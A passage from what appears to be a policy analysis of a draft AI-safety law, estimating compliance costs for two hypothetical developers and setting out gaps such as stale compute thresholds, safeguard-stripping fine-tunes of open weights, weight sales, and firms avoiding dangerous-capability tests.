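| Developer | What it owes | Yearly cost | Share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in 2027 | Notice and incident reports | $22,000 | 0.15 per cent |
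| A in 2028 | The same | $22,000 | 0.02 per cent |
| A in 2029 | The same, plus a short-form framework and outside tests | $522,000 | 0.15 per cent |
| A in 2030 | The same as in 2029 | $522,000 | 0.06 per cent |
| B, if the Office never designates it | Notice and incident reports | $22,000 | At least 0.2 per cent |
| B, once the Office designates it | The same, plus a short-form framework and outside tests | $522,000 | More than 5 per cent |

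Over the four years A would pay about $1.1 million and B, if the Office designated it in 2027, about $2.1 million. B's founders could fairly complain about paying nearly twice as much on a hundredth of A's 2030 sales. But B's revenue is a poor measure of what it can afford, because $2.1 million is about a tenth of 1 per cent of the $2 billion it raised. If the outside tests cost five times as much as assumed, B's four-year total would be about $5.3 million, still under 0.3 per cent of the money raised.

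A company that trains at B's scale on a few million dollars of grants would have a stronger complaint. It would owe only the notice and the incident procedure unless the Office found a listed capability, in which case a public fund could pay for its outside tests.

Legislators may be less willing to vote for this draft than for the existing laws. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Illinois act passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. But that act exempts the middle tier from fines and imposes no duties on a company like B, so the votes are weak evidence of support for a law that fines the middle tier and imposes duties on companies like B.

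### What the draft still misses

The notice threshold will become outdated like the others. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model as capable as B's first one will take less than 10^24 operations by early 2029, or by about May 2028 if it falls sixfold a year. A new company could then build such a model without notifying anyone. The Office would need the power to move this threshold as well as the one for frameworks, but lowering it would bring in more and more harmless companies.

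A company that modifies someone else's model could also escape the notice requirement. Suppose A publishes the weights of its 2028 model, and a five-person firm spends $7,000 on further training that strips out the safeguards. The firm's own training uses about 10^22 operations, so it owes no notice. EU law has the same gap, because the firm is far below the one-third threshold for modifications, which would cost about $14 million to reach in this case. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach that threshold. The Office could use section 4 against the firm, but it would first have to hear of it.

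The draft puts its duties on whoever trained the model, as the state laws do. If B ran out of money and sold its weights to a company that had never trained a model, the buyer wouldn't have to give notice or, under section 2, report incidents. New York's earlier bill dealt with transfers of all the rights in a model. The amended act requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement when ownership changes, which wouldn't help with B. A drafter can close this gap by adding that anyone who acquires a model takes over its developer's duties.

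Dishonest companies are harder to deal with. Chip-rental records would expose some false figures, but B could easily afford to buy a thousand chips of its own. A developer in a country that doesn't cooperate could also ignore the notice duty and sell to foreign customers through intermediaries.

B might also avoid testing its model for the dangerous skill, since section 2 would make it report the result. The Office can run its own tests under section 4, but it can't test every company. Nobody knows how many companies would file notices at 10^24 operations. If 300 did so each year and the Office had enough specialists for ten thorough evaluations, it would examine one company in 30. The notice asks for total spending to help the Office choose which companies to test. B uses about as much compute as any other start-up with a small model, but few such start-ups spend hundreds of millions of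 dollars a year, so officials would have good reason to test B first.
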